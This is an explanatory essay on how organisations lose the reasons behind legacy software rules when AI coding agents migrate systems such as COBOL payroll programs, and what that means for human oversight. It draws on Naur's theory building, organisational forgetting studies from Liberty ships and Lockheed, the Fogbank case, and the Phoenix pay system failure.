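# Institutional knowledge loss when AI rewrites software systems, and what it means for human oversight

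## What does an old system know that nobody has written down?

A legacy system is an old computer system that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change. Banks, insurers, airlines and government departments use many of them to pay staff, collect tax or move money between accounts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 69 such systems for its report *Information Technology* (2025) and picked out the 11 most in need of modernisation. These 11 ranged from 23 to 60 years old, and the Department of Defense, which ran the oldest, had no plan for replacing it.

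Many of these systems are written in COBOL, a business programming language that dates from 1959. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, estimates in *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) that COBOL handles 95% of cash-machine transactions in the United States. The article promotes the company's own tool for replacing COBOL, so the figure deserves some caution, but nobody seriously disputes that the language is widely used.

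COBOL has lasted even though programmers could translate it into newer languages long before AI could. Matt Brasier, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told VentureBeat that modernising it has been "a technically solved problem for a while", but that the cost is high and the return low. Anthropic attributes the cost to understanding the old code, which it says was more expensive than rewriting it. IBM, whose mainframe computers run much of the world's COBOL, objected to Anthropic's pitch, ITPro reported, arguing that moving the code cannot replicate decades of integration between hardware and software. All three can be right, and each gives managers a reason to keep postponing the work.

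Waiting also carries risks. Two Treasury systems on GAO's list are 59 and 51 years old and run on COBOL and assembly language (instructions close to the machine's own), which fewer and fewer people know how to support. Old code also stops matching its specification, because programmers patch it for decades without updating the document. The result, according to *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026), is a large and opaque mass of code. Researchers can seldom study such code because companies keep it private, so *Spec2COBOLRot* proposes using AI agents to generate realistically decayed COBOL for them.

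### What an AI agent does when it rewrites a system

A rewrite, or migration, replaces a system's code with new code, often in another language, that is meant to do the same job. A coding agent is a language model with access to files and a command line. It writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. (On COBOL this loop often breaks, as the agent vendor Cognition (2026) admits, because the agent's own machine cannot run programs designed for a mainframe.)

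In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) used a coding agent to move 12 features of a business system for shopping malls to C#. The system had been in use for over two decades and was written in Visual Basic 6, a language Microsoft dropped in 2008. Alves, the engineer who maintains it, gave the agent a separate folder for each feature, containing a read-only copy of the old source code, an empty template for the new version and instruction files. He then entered one standard prompt and let the agent work without feedback. A session took just under five minutes on average and cost about $1.66 for a simple feature and $10.28 for a complex one.

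Before the sessions, Alves went through the old code by hand and catalogued 160 rules and 171 database operations. Afterwards, he looked for each rule in the new code, ran both versions and compared their effects on the database. The average match was 70%. Someone who did not maintain the system might have produced the same catalogue, since it came from the source code, but the study did not test this. The check took far more of an expert's attention than the rewrite did.

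For large systems the procedure has more stages. In a July guide to its own migrations, Anthropic (2026) describes how developers first agree a rulebook with the model for translating each construct of the old language into the new one. Agents map the dependencies between files and list the gaps where the new language requires something that the old one left unstated. The developers try the rules on a few files and throw the results away. Then many agents translate in parallel while others review their work, and each compiler error, crash or failed test is assigned to an agent. If a mistake keeps recurring, the developer amends the rulebook and has the agents regenerate the affected files. The last stage is to compare the behaviour of the old and new programs.

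Throughout this process, the old code serves as the specification. The guide states: "Your original codebase is the ground truth either way." The gaps on the list are technical, such as which part of a program must release a block of memory, and no stage involves finding out why a rule exists. That omission is reasonable for the software tools Anthropic was migrating, but less obviously so for a pension system. *CoSTAR* (2026), a paper on summarising COBOL, recommends recovering and documenting an organisation's business knowledge first, though this is slower than direct migration of this kind. It also cites a reported plan by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, to migrate over 60 million lines of US government COBOL with AI.

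### A payroll rule that nobody can explain

Howard (2026), in *The Last Person Who Knows Why*, illustrates the difficulty with an invented payroll program that calculates pay, overtime, leave and deductions. For a small group of employees who meet certain conditions, the program calculates overtime differently in one pay period near the end of the year. This exception is forty years old, and nobody in the payroll office can say what it is for. Howard doesn't give numbers for this rule, but suppose the program pays overtime at double the hourly rate, rather than one and a half times, if an employee's group code is 7 and the pay period is the 25th of 26.

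That line about group 7 is a business rule, meaning a condition or calculation that carries out a policy. The rationale is the reason the rule exists, and several different rationales could have led a programmer to write the same few lines. A court may have ordered this treatment for this class of employee. A labour agreement may have required it and then expired without anybody removing the rule. The rule may have worked around a limitation in an accounting system that the organisation scrapped long ago. Or a bug may have produced a wrong result in 1987, and somebody added a second calculation to compensate.

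But the organisation should respond differently in each case. If the court order still stands, removing the exception would underpay people in breach of the order. If the agreement has lapsed, the employer has been paying double time out of habit, and managers and probably the union should decide whether to stop. If the accounting system is gone, the exception has no purpose. The bug is the worst case because the two wrong calculations cancel out, so a rewrite that removes only one of them introduces a fault that the old system did not have.

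Organisations usually protect themselves here with tests. They record what the old system does and check that the replacement gives the same outputs for the same inputs, which engineers call behavioural equivalence. Howard thinks these tests are essential, but says they show only that the new system behaves like the old one in the cases they cover, not that the old behaviour was right. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026), a paper on checking moves from COBOL to Java, reports that test data often covers a limited number of real scenarios and leaves many unusual ones untested. A test built from June's payroll, for example, would miss an exception that applies to a few people once a year. More thorough testing would catch a rewrite that dropped the exception by accident, but it would not help an organisation work out whether the exception should have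 been kept.

The same paper uses the term "broken-as-usual" for behaviour that departs from a product's original definition but has become part of the system over time. Staff build their habits around such behaviour, so correcting it can also do damage.

### Where the knowledge sits

A patient reader can work out what the payroll program does from its code. The reasons for what it does may be in a court file, an old agreement, a memo or one person's memory. The staff also know how to work around the program's flaws. Suppose the group code lags behind whenever someone transfers in November, and a clerk corrects those cases by hand each December. The code contains no trace of that correction, so an agent that reads only the code cannot reproduce it. Worse, if the new system updates group codes promptly and nobody tells the clerk, the December correction will introduce errors.

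Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, or cannot fully. Cognition gives the example of a retiring COBOL expert who knows at a glance that a field named WS-FIELD-01 holds a tax number, because they have spent thirty years working with one company's naming habits.

The standard account of where organisations keep such knowledge comes from the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson (*Academy of Management Review*, 1991). Anderson and Sun (2010), in *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, counted more than 300 articles that cite it. Walsh and Ungson treat organisational memory as information from an organisation's past that its members can use in present decisions. In their account, it is spread across five kinds of place, with no central store. The five are set out below with invented examples from the payroll office.

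| Store | What it holds | In the payroll office |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | What members remember | A clerk who recalls the negotiations of the 1980s |
| Culture | Shared language and ways of seeing problems | "Nobody touches the December run" |
| Transformations | The logic and procedures that turn inputs into outputs | The payroll program; the clerk's yearly correction |
| Structures | Roles and who answers to whom | A labour relations office that once approved all exceptions |
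| Ecology | The physical workplace | Payroll and labour relations on the same corridor |

Software belongs under transformations, which Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories* describes as an organisation's procedures and formalised systems. Walsh and Ungson also count sources outside the organisation. In the payroll case, a court or a union may well have the only surviving record of the reason.

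A rewrite replaces part of one row, but it can also make the knowledge in the other rows useless. The clerk's memory of the negotiations helps only if the people in charge of the new system know that the clerk exists. People in one office may never think to ask what people in another remember. For this reason, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* counts the working relationships between employees as a separate store of knowledge, alongside minds, files and databases.

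An organisation can lose the reasons for a decision even when no old code is involved. Howard describes a case at GAO, which paid about a million dollars in 2021 for a plan to modernise its computing, then changed strategy less than eighteen months after finalising the plan. Nobody documented the decision to change, and GAO's inspector general reported in August 2026 that later officials were not fully aware of the reasoning behind it.

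### Naur's theory of a program

The most ambitious account of what programmers know, and why documents fail to capture it, comes from a 1984 lecture by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, published as *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory, and that program text and documentation are secondary.

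He began from two cases. In one, a group of programmers had written a good compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group was motivated and competent, had the full annotated code and a good deal of written discussion of the design, and could ask the original programmers for advice. They still proposed several additions that would have wrecked the compiler's simplicity and that ignored features it already had, even though its documentation discussed those features at length. Each time, the original programmers saw the problem instantly and suggested something simpler. Later programmers took over the extended compiler without such advice. About ten years on, one of the original programmers learned that the old structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

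The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since it was being designed. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance from the producer, but kept running into difficulties that the producer's staff cleared up easily.

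Naur borrowed the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory in this sense can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. A programmer who has the theory of the payroll program can explain how it relates to the world, including who the people behind group code 7 are. The programmer can also say why each part is as it is, including why the overtime exception exists, and can fit changes in sensibly. For example, if the employer and the union settle new overtime terms, someone has to decide whether the old exception still applies.

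Naur went further and held that nobody could write the theory down in full, even with unlimited time. Changing a program well depends on seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already handles, and people recognise such resemblances as they recognise faces or tunes, without criteria they could state. Naur called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may go on running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" for a new team to revive a program, by which he meant rebuilding its theory, from documentation alone. He conceded that new programmers would nearly always have some contact with the old theory, which would make revival possible, but it would still be expensive and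 could produce a theory at odds with the code.

This evidence is thin, because Naur had two cases, which he had either lived through or heard about from participants, and no comparison group. He complains in the same paper that nobody had tested programming methods with controlled experiments, but his own view hadn't been tested that way either. The programmer Al Sweigart disputes the strong claim in *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"* (2025). He argues that a newcomer can learn to understand a program from its source code, though inefficiently, and that documentation usually falls short because organisations want to ship the product and neglect it.

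The payroll exception suggests that Sweigart and Naur are each right about something different. If a court order lies behind it, one comment giving the date and the case would have preserved the rationale. But Sweigart's remedy of reading the source fails here, because the order was never in the source. Naur's stronger claim matters more for handling a new demand, where no list of past reasons, however complete, settles what to do next. His account is also incomplete, because he puts the theory in the heads of programmers, while in a bank or a ministry it is lawyers, payroll staff and policy officials who know much of the rationale, and they have never seen the code.

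By Naur's definition, the payroll program may have died decades before any AI worked on it. He advised discarding the text of a dead program and letting a new team solve the problem afresh, though Sweigart thinks starting from scratch is often a mistake. An AI migration does almost the reverse, because it treats the old text as the authority and can finish without any team having formed a theory of the result. Whether an AI could have such a theory itself is disputed. But Naur's advice assumes that somebody can still state the problem, and nobody in the payroll office can say whether double time for group 7 is part of it.

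### What there is to oversee

Human oversight here means people's ability to notice that a system is wrong, judge what would be right, and correct or stop it. A rewrite involves three things to oversee, each requiring different knowledge.

One thing people need to oversee is the AI while it rewrites the system. Anthropic's July guide advises developers to watch for patterns of failure and to "review loop results, not code". This requires a standard of success, and developers can use the old system's behaviour as that standard with little extra work. Anthropic's February article on COBOL gives people a larger role. The client's COBOL engineers contribute their understanding of regulation and business priorities, and the client's team decides which scenarios subject-matter experts should check by hand. Yet the article opens by saying that the developers who built these systems retired years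 ago and took their institutional knowledge with them, so the plan relies on the same people whose absence made it necessary.

Another is the rewritten system once it is in use. Suppose the new payroll program has lost the exception. In December a few employees are paid less than the year before, and perhaps one complains. A clerk then has to judge whether double time was ever due, and a programmer has to find the right place in code that no colleague wrote. If the new program has kept an exception that lapsed in 1990, probably nobody will complain. Howard remarks that users adjust to such rules and auditors learn to expect them.

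The last is the organisation itself, which has to answer to auditors and the public. The current edition of GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, took effect for US federal agencies with fiscal year 2026. It requires managers to document their internal controls, the checks an agency uses to make sure it meets its objectives. GAO says good documentation conveys the "who, what, when, where, and why" of those controls, keeps the knowledge from being limited to a few people, and helps managers pass it on to outside auditors. The Green Book leaves the amount of documentation to managers' judgement and does not require a written reason for every overtime rule. But an agency that can say only that its new system matches the old one has not explained to its auditor why the system works as it does. The agency can't leave that explanation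 to a contractor, because managers remain responsible for controls over work they outsource.

An organisation can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, the agents may have followed every instruction and passed every test, but the payroll office may still be unable to tell an employee or a judge whether the December figure is correct.

The question is whether rewriting old systems with AI removes knowledge that people need to notice, judge and correct what the new systems do. The fair comparison is with what would happen otherwise, which in most places is an ageing system and a shrinking staff. Anthropic describes the institutional knowledge in COBOL systems as something that "now exists only in the code itself". If that is true, staff have little of this knowledge left to lose, and an agent that documents forgotten workflows during a rewrite could leave them knowing more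 than before. But the old code, including its comments, names and oddities, is evidence of why the system was built as it was, and an organisation that retires the code may not keep it or anyone who can read it. New staff also presumably learned the system through the slow, expensive work of understanding it before changing it, which AI now makes much cheaper.

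## How do organisations forget what they once knew?

Economists measured how organisations learn long before they measured how they forget. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft makers needed less labour per plane the more planes they had already built. Benkard recounts in *Learning and Forgetting* that Wright's figures led engineers to accept a "20 percent learning curve", in which labour per unit falls by a fifth each time total output doubles. Taken literally, the curve implies that experience lasts for ever, so a factory could close for ten years, lose its entire workforce and reopen as efficient as before.

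Argote (2013), in *Organizational Forgetting*, lists some of the ways organisations lose experience: people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete and social networks decay. All of these could happen at once in the payroll office with the unexplained overtime rule. It is harder to establish how quickly the experience is lost.

### A learning curve with a leak

Researchers usually model forgetting by letting the stock of experience shrink each month while new work tops it up:

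K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the organisation's stock of production knowledge in month t, q(t) is its output that month, and λ (lambda) is the share of last month's stock that survives. Wright's curve is the special case in which λ equals 1. Unit cost falls as K rises, typically as A × K^(−b), where A is a constant and b reflects how quickly people learn. For a 20% learning curve, b is about 0.32.

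If a shipyard builds nothing for 12 months, its stock K is multiplied by λ each month with nothing added. With λ at 0.75, about 3% of the stock is left after the year, and on a 20% learning curve the yard's next ship takes three times as much labour as its last. With λ at 0.95, about 54% is left and the next ship takes only 22% more labour.

Forgetting also affects a yard that never stops building. If it finishes q = 10 ships every month, its stock of experience levels off at q/(1−λ), which is 200 ships' worth when λ is 0.95 but only 40 when λ is 0.75. If the yard then slows to 5 ships a month, its stock gradually falls by half, however many ships it has already built, because older work counts for less than recent work.

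Researchers cannot observe K, so they try different values of λ and keep the one that best accounts for the recorded labour hours. This works only if the rate of production varies a good deal. Benkard points out that when output is steady, the same records may fit either 20% learning with no forgetting or 25% learning with 5% forgetting.

### Liberty ships and airliners

The best-known estimate of how fast organisations forget comes from Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards built rapidly during the Second World War. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) compared monthly labour and output across the yards to estimate, among other things, λ, the share of knowledge retained from one month to the next. They concluded that knowledge depreciated fast. Yards that started late began with an advantage over earlier ones, but once a yard was running, it no longer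 seemed to gain from what other yards were learning. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes César Hidalgo, who puts the yards' rate of loss at 15% to 25% a month.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records in the US National Archives to control for changes in what the yards were building, and found much slower forgetting. A yard that switches to a more complicated vessel needs more hours per ship, and an analysis that treats all ships as identical will count those extra hours as lost knowledge. Thompson also tried other forms of the learning curve and examined the relationship between forgetting and labour turnover. Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate of forgetting as 3% to 6% a month, though Thompson says it "may well be zero".

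Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner offers a better test because demand for it varied so much. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at a rate of 4 to 42 a year, and gave Benkard the direct labour hours for each one. The hours for the first 112 aircraft closely followed the ordinary learning curve, falling to 226,000 for number 112, about a sixth of what the first had taken. The hours then began to rise, which should not happen if experience only accumulates.

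Benkard's model explained the pattern far better when he let experience decay. The sum of squared errors, a measure of the gap between the model and the data, fell from 12.9 to 2.9. When he also allowed for differences between versions of the aircraft, he estimated λ at 0.96 a month, which leaves 61% of the stock of experience after a year. The other explanations he considered fit less well. Machinists went on strike in late 1977, but Lockheed was building few aircraft at the time, and hours peaked again in March 1980. Output was high during that second peak, whereas if Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on through the slump, hours per aircraft should have been highest when output was lowest.

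Benkard explains the loss mostly by workers moving between jobs. When Lockheed laid people off, its union contract let senior workers take the jobs of junior ones, a practice known as "bumping". When it hired again, it had to fill vacancies from within where it could, so a single opening could shift as many as ten people into work they had to learn. A firm can forget in this way even if none of its workers forgets anything. Lockheed's workers may also have forgotten some of what they knew, since one assembly could take four weeks and they repeated some tasks only rarely. The data cannot separate the effect of this forgetting from the effect of the job changes.

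The table compares these rates. The last column applies the same 20% learning curve to all of them to show the effect of a year without production.

| Estimate | Monthly loss | Stock left after 12 idle months | Labour on the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 | 15% to 25% | 14% to 3% | 1.9 to 3 times as much |
| Liberty ships, re-estimated | 3% to 6%, possibly zero | 69% to 48%, possibly all | 13% to 27% more, possibly no more |
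| Lockheed L-1011 | 4% | 61% | 17% more |

Even the Lockheed result is disputed. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a reply by the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. They found that labour costs at both companies rose slightly after strikes and soon returned to normal. They attributed the rise to individual workers getting rusty, and argued that the supervisors, who had stayed on, kept the organisation's knowledge intact. They then modelled the effects of parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for spare parts, which could mean stripping unfinished planes. The model closely matched McDonnell Douglas's costs without including any organisational forgetting. For Lockheed, they had no records of parts shortages and used a substitute measure, but forgetting still played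 a much smaller role than in the original analysis.

The strike evidence seems weaker than claimed, because strikers return to the jobs they left, whereas Benkard's workers came back to different jobs or not at all. The parts shortages are a more serious objection, because they could well have got worse just as Lockheed was trying to speed up. A loss of 25% a month looks much too high, and anything between zero and about 6% remains plausible. These figures all measure how many hours a firm needs to make a product, not whether its staff could still tell that the product was faulty.

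### Forgetting by accident and on purpose

Managers sometimes want their organisations to forget. The management scholars Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips based a theory of forgetting on case studies of international business alliances. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, presents a version for managers that distinguishes accidental from intentional forgetting, and long-established knowledge from new knowledge. The examples here come from the invented payroll office.

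| | Established knowledge | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental** | Memory decay: the clerk who remembers the union negotiations retires | Failure to capture: a developer finds out during the rewrite why a rule exists, fixes the test and writes nothing down |
| **Intentional** | Unlearning: the office stops correcting group codes by hand each December | Avoiding bad habits: the office declines to copy a contractor's practice of overriding the program without a record |

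Forgetting is useful when old knowledge produces bad results or stops people from learning something better. After a rewrite, people can usefully forget many things, such as the clerk's December correction once the new program makes it unnecessary.

But to forget a rule safely, an organisation has to know why it has the rule. If the payroll office has accidentally lost the reason for the overtime exception, it can only guess, and many managers will keep the rule to be safe. Accidental forgetting therefore makes deliberate forgetting harder. A migration that faithfully reproduces the old program makes this worse, because it preserves every rule, good or bad, but none of the reasons.

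It is unclear how often each kind of forgetting happens. *Organizational forgetting Part I*, a systematic review, describes the research as fragmented across fields that use different methods. Much of what follows therefore rests on individual cases, and two of the most instructive involve nuclear weapons.

### Could anyone uninvent the bomb?

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, meaning that people could lose the ability to design them. They disagreed with the usual view that this is impossible because the physics is in print, arguing that a designer needs more than the printed physics. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) includes a version of the study as its final chapter.

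Their argument depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store it and pass it on without meeting. People cannot fully pass on tacit knowledge in a document.

Experts easily overlook tacit knowledge, as the making of the first atomic bomb showed. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part, and turning it into a bomb to be simple by comparison, as MacKenzie and Spinardi explained in The Independent. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks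 that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at the countries that built the bomb after the United States. If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with the American design should have been able to copy it quickly. The Soviet Union received a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 and tested its first bomb in August 1949. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, did not test one until October 1952. These comparisons are loose because both countries spent much of that time building the plants that made the plutonium.

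MacKenzie and Spinardi's other evidence came from weapons designers. The computer programs designers used to predict how a weapon would behave were approximations, and it took judgement to know how far to trust them. Designers acquired that judgement by designing weapons, seeing them tested and working beside older colleagues. If design stopped long enough for a whole generation to retire, the two researchers argued, new designers would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it. A ban on testing could have a similar but slower effect, even in a country that kept its weapons.

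They did not think the weapons would become impossible to build, since anyone starting again would know that a bomb can work and would have much better computers than the designers of 1945. They also had no example of a country losing the ability altogether, so uninvention is a prediction, though a hopeful one for supporters of disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) draws on the same field, the social study of science and technology, to ask what would make disarmament hard to reverse. The same loss would be a problem in a bank or a tax office, where people still have to answer for the system.

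### Fogbank

The United States lost the ability, at least for some years, to make a classified material code-named Fogbank, which is part of the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, won't say what the material is or does. The government made it in the 1980s, then decided in the early 1990s to end production and dismantle the plant. In 2000, it decided to resume production to refurbish the W76 and keep it in service, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

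GAO later reported that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records of the process and nearly all the staff who understood it had left. NNSA had to rebuild its production capacity from nothing. When it ran into trouble in the 2007 fiscal year, it ordered the development of a substitute as a backup.

The popular history site Historic Mysteries traces the trouble to an impurity that the original Fogbank contained and the new batches lacked. The material needed the impurity, but the people who first made Fogbank had not known that. Modern plants cleaned the ingredients by methods that had not existed in the 1980s, and the cleaning removed the substance that produced the impurity. Historic Mysteries is not an authority on warheads, but Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which refers readers to a 2009 article in Los Alamos's own weapons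 journal, also singles out the impurity. Once the scientists understood it, they could control the material's quality better than their predecessors had. Production succeeded from the spring of 2008.

NNSA rejected GAO's account. In *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), reprinted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency insisted that it "did not lose the recipe". It said it had met the difficulties that anyone should expect when restarting a complex process, though it admitted that retirements had made them worse. The agency had an obvious interest in sounding reassuring, but its critics had interests too. Nuclear Watch New Mexico complains that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing entirely new warheads. The title of the Los Alamos article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", is hard to reconcile with the agency's denial.

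The dispute matters less than it seems to, because a perfect copy of the recipe would not have mentioned the impurity. Nor could the retired staff have explained its role if NNSA had brought every one of them back, though one of them might have remembered how the old plant prepared its ingredients. The old process contained something that no person knew, and it worked for as long as nobody improved it. (Benkard heard a related worry from aircraft executives, who avoided changing a production process once it was running because even an improvement could upset workers' routines.)

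Software can have the same kind of hidden dependence. Suppose an old payroll program cuts off fractions of a cent because of the way its machine stores numbers, and the pension office has for decades adjusted its own totals to match. A developer who introduces proper rounding removes a flaw that those adjustments depend on, just as cleaner ingredients removed an impurity that Fogbank depended on. Interviewing experts would not reveal the problem, because none of them know about it. Comparing the old and new outputs probably would, and the Fogbank scientists likewise succeeded by finding out how the old material differed from the new.

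### From factories to software

When a shipyard stops building ships, its workers stop practising. A payroll program can keep producing payslips after everyone who understood it has left, without anyone learning from them. So if the depreciation formula applies to software at all, the output that replenishes the stock of knowledge should be the work people do on the program, such as repairs, changes and explanations to auditors. An organisation that ran a system for years without such work would then lose knowledge of it, as an idle shipyard loses knowledge of shipbuilding. This is an inference from the model, and none of the ship or aircraft studies tested it.

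People noticed the loss of knowledge when Lockheed's hours per aircraft rose and when the new Fogbank failed to match the old. In software, as Naur observed, the loss can stay invisible until someone has to change the program. An organisation could therefore understand its software far less well than it needs to without any measurement showing it.

In other ways, lost knowledge is easier to recover in software than in manufacturing. The old code is a complete record of what the program does, including every exception, and a machine can run it again at almost no cost. Lockheed had no such record of how its best assemblers worked, and NNSA had dismantled its plant. An organisation that keeps its old program working can therefore recover much that a factory would lose for good, but it cannot recover the reasons for the program's behaviour this way.

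The monthly rates do not transfer to software maintenance because they come from physical work in places where people changed jobs constantly. A team that looks after old software may consist of four people who have worked together for twenty years. Its knowledge would hardly decline until one of them retired, and then it would drop by a quarter at once, which a smooth curve describes badly. The nuclear designers are a closer match because they are few, highly trained and dependent on judgement they learned from one another, although programmers can run a test whenever they like and weapons designers have not been able to since 1992.

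Benkard also found that when Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011 on the same production line, experience carried over only in part. Benkard estimates that about 70% of the tasks overlapped. Staff who know a COBOL payroll program in detail face something similar when a Java version replaces it. They still remember the old program, but some of what they know no longer applies, including where to look when a figure seems wrong. Lockheed's workers learned the new version by building it, but if an AI agent does the rewriting, the organisation's staff may get very little of that practice.

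Kleiner and his colleagues found more encouraging evidence in the strikes. Costs recovered quickly at both companies and, if the researchers' explanation is right, a fairly small group of supervisors had kept enough knowledge to restart the work. A payroll office might also manage with a few people, provided they still had to work on the program often enough to stay in practice.

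## What happened when organisations outsourced or replaced systems before AI?

When organisations outsource a system, they deliberately give up the hands-on work that keeps their staff in practice. Companies and governments have for decades paid suppliers to run or rebuild their software, so their experience is the nearest precedent for handing a rewrite to an AI agent.

### How a client loses the ability to judge its supplier

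Organisations tend to lose this knowledge in stages. Suppose the payroll office with the unexplained overtime rule outsources its program to a supplier, and the four programmers who maintain it move to the supplier too. Very little changes at first, because the office can still call the same four people. But the supplier can now assign them to another client, and the office no longer traces faults or alters rules itself. After a few years, the office staff who once helped with this work are out of practice, and newer staff have never done it.

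The last skill an organisation loses is the ability to buy well. If the employer and the union agree on a new overtime rate, somebody in the office has to tell the supplier exactly which employees it covers, judge whether the quoted price is fair and check the new calculation. A contract manager who has never worked on the program can see whether the supplier delivered on time, but has to take the supplier's word for most of the rest.

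*Core IS Capabilities for Exploiting Information Technology* (1998), by the management scholars David Feeny and Leslie Willcocks, lists nine capabilities that a client should keep. Four concern suppliers directly: informed buying, contract facilitation (sorting out problems between users and the supplier), contract monitoring and vendor development. The others are leadership, business systems thinking, relationship building, architecture planning and "making technology work", which means having a few technical people who can fix the problems that no supplier will take responsibility for.

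This is hard because good technical people become less skilled, or leave, if the client gives them nothing technical to do. Willcocks and Feeny returned to the framework with Olson in 2006 to discuss how organisations could put it into practice. The framework is a checklist reasoned from case research, so it doesn't measure how much harm each capability prevents.

Some clients have brought outsourced work back in house, which researchers call backsourcing. Bhagwatwar, Hackney and Desouza examined two large examples in 2011, the American bank JPMorgan Chase and the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, and proposed a framework for reabsorbing the knowledge. JPMorgan signed a seven-year, $5 billion contract with IBM in late 2002 and transferred about 4,000 people to IBM, then cancelled the contract in 2004 after merging with another bank. Sainsbury's ended its contract with Accenture in 2005.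 Both clients recovered much of the knowledge by taking back many of the people who had been doing the work. These are only two cases, though, and clients that had lost too much knowledge to run their own systems might never have tried backsourcing.

### Phoenix: the experts left before the software changed

The Canadian government's Phoenix pay system is the closest real counterpart to the invented payroll office. In 2009 the government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees. The Auditor General of Canada, in *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), counted more than 80,000 pay rules from over 105 collective agreements and other contracts. The old software did not apply all of these rules by itself. About 2,000 pay advisers across 101 departments and agencies entered changes, corrected errors and carried out many steps by hand.

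Goss Gilroy's *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a study by consultants the government hired in 2017, found that maintaining the old pay system depended on specialised IT and pay staff who were already leaving at a high rate. The department in charge had described the system as "close to imminent collapse".

The government decided to buy a commercial pay package, which IBM would customise, and to move the pay work of 46 departments to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Between May 2012 and early 2016 it eliminated about 1,200 adviser posts in those departments and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff. The other 55 departments kept their own advisers, about 800 in all. The government expected to save $70 million a year, mainly by employing fewer advisers. (All the Phoenix figures are in Canadian dollars.)

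Before the move to Miramichi, each pay adviser handled 184 employees' files on average. The department expected 200 after the move and 400 once Phoenix was running. By July 2015, with the old software still in use, the advisers in Miramichi handled only about 150 each, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The auditors blamed this largely on a lack of training and experience, since many of the experienced advisers had not moved to Miramichi. The centre could handle about 69,000 files but had already received 92,000.

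Output fell by almost a fifth before the software changed, which is the best evidence in this case that losing experienced people did damage. Some of the fall may be due to distance, because the new advisers worked far from most of the employees they were paying. But managers had promised a rise, and a fall that large should have made them stop. Instead, they kept their forecast of 400 files per adviser and sent the centre another 92,000 files.

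### What the project dropped

In the spring of 2012, IBM told the department that building and introducing Phoenix would cost $274 million, but the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls spending, had approved $155 million. The three executives running the project cut the work to fit the budget instead of asking for more money. The Auditor General of Canada found that they had removed or postponed more than 100 important functions. When Phoenix went live, it could not process requests for retroactive pay or calculate some increases in acting pay, which employees earn while standing in for a superior. Acting pay later accounted for about a quarter of all outstanding requests.

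Any experienced adviser could have warned that departments often entered pay changes after the event, but the department did not ask. It never gave other departments the full list of planned functions or sought out their experience of complicated cases. The government still had this knowledge, since hundreds of people who had it were working in the 55 departments that had kept their advisers.

Testing was also poor. The department had identified 984 functions that advisers would need. The auditors checked 111 and found 30 missing. A fifth of the other 81 had failed a test, and nobody had retested them. The executives planned a trial run with one department but cancelled it in June 2015, because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch. Advisers from only six departments took part in the final round of testing, which the project never finished.

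On 11 February 2016 the consultancy Gartner recommended starting with the departments with the simplest pay and running the old and new systems side by side. A week later, the executives told the department's deputy minister, its most senior official, that everything was ready. The deputy minister had no independent source of advice on the project. Phoenix took over pay for 34 departments on 24 February and for the other 67 on 21 April.

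### How the errors grew

The auditors counted the pay requests waiting at Miramichi before and after the launch. A request might be a promotion to enter or an error to fix.

| Month-end | Stage | Requests waiting | Employees affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Miramichi has finished hiring | 41,774 | 15,480 |
| January 2016 | Last month before Phoenix | 95,589 | 35,912 |
| April 2016 | All departments on Phoenix | 206,223 | 72,182 |
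| June 2017 | End of the audit | 494,534 | 152,517 |

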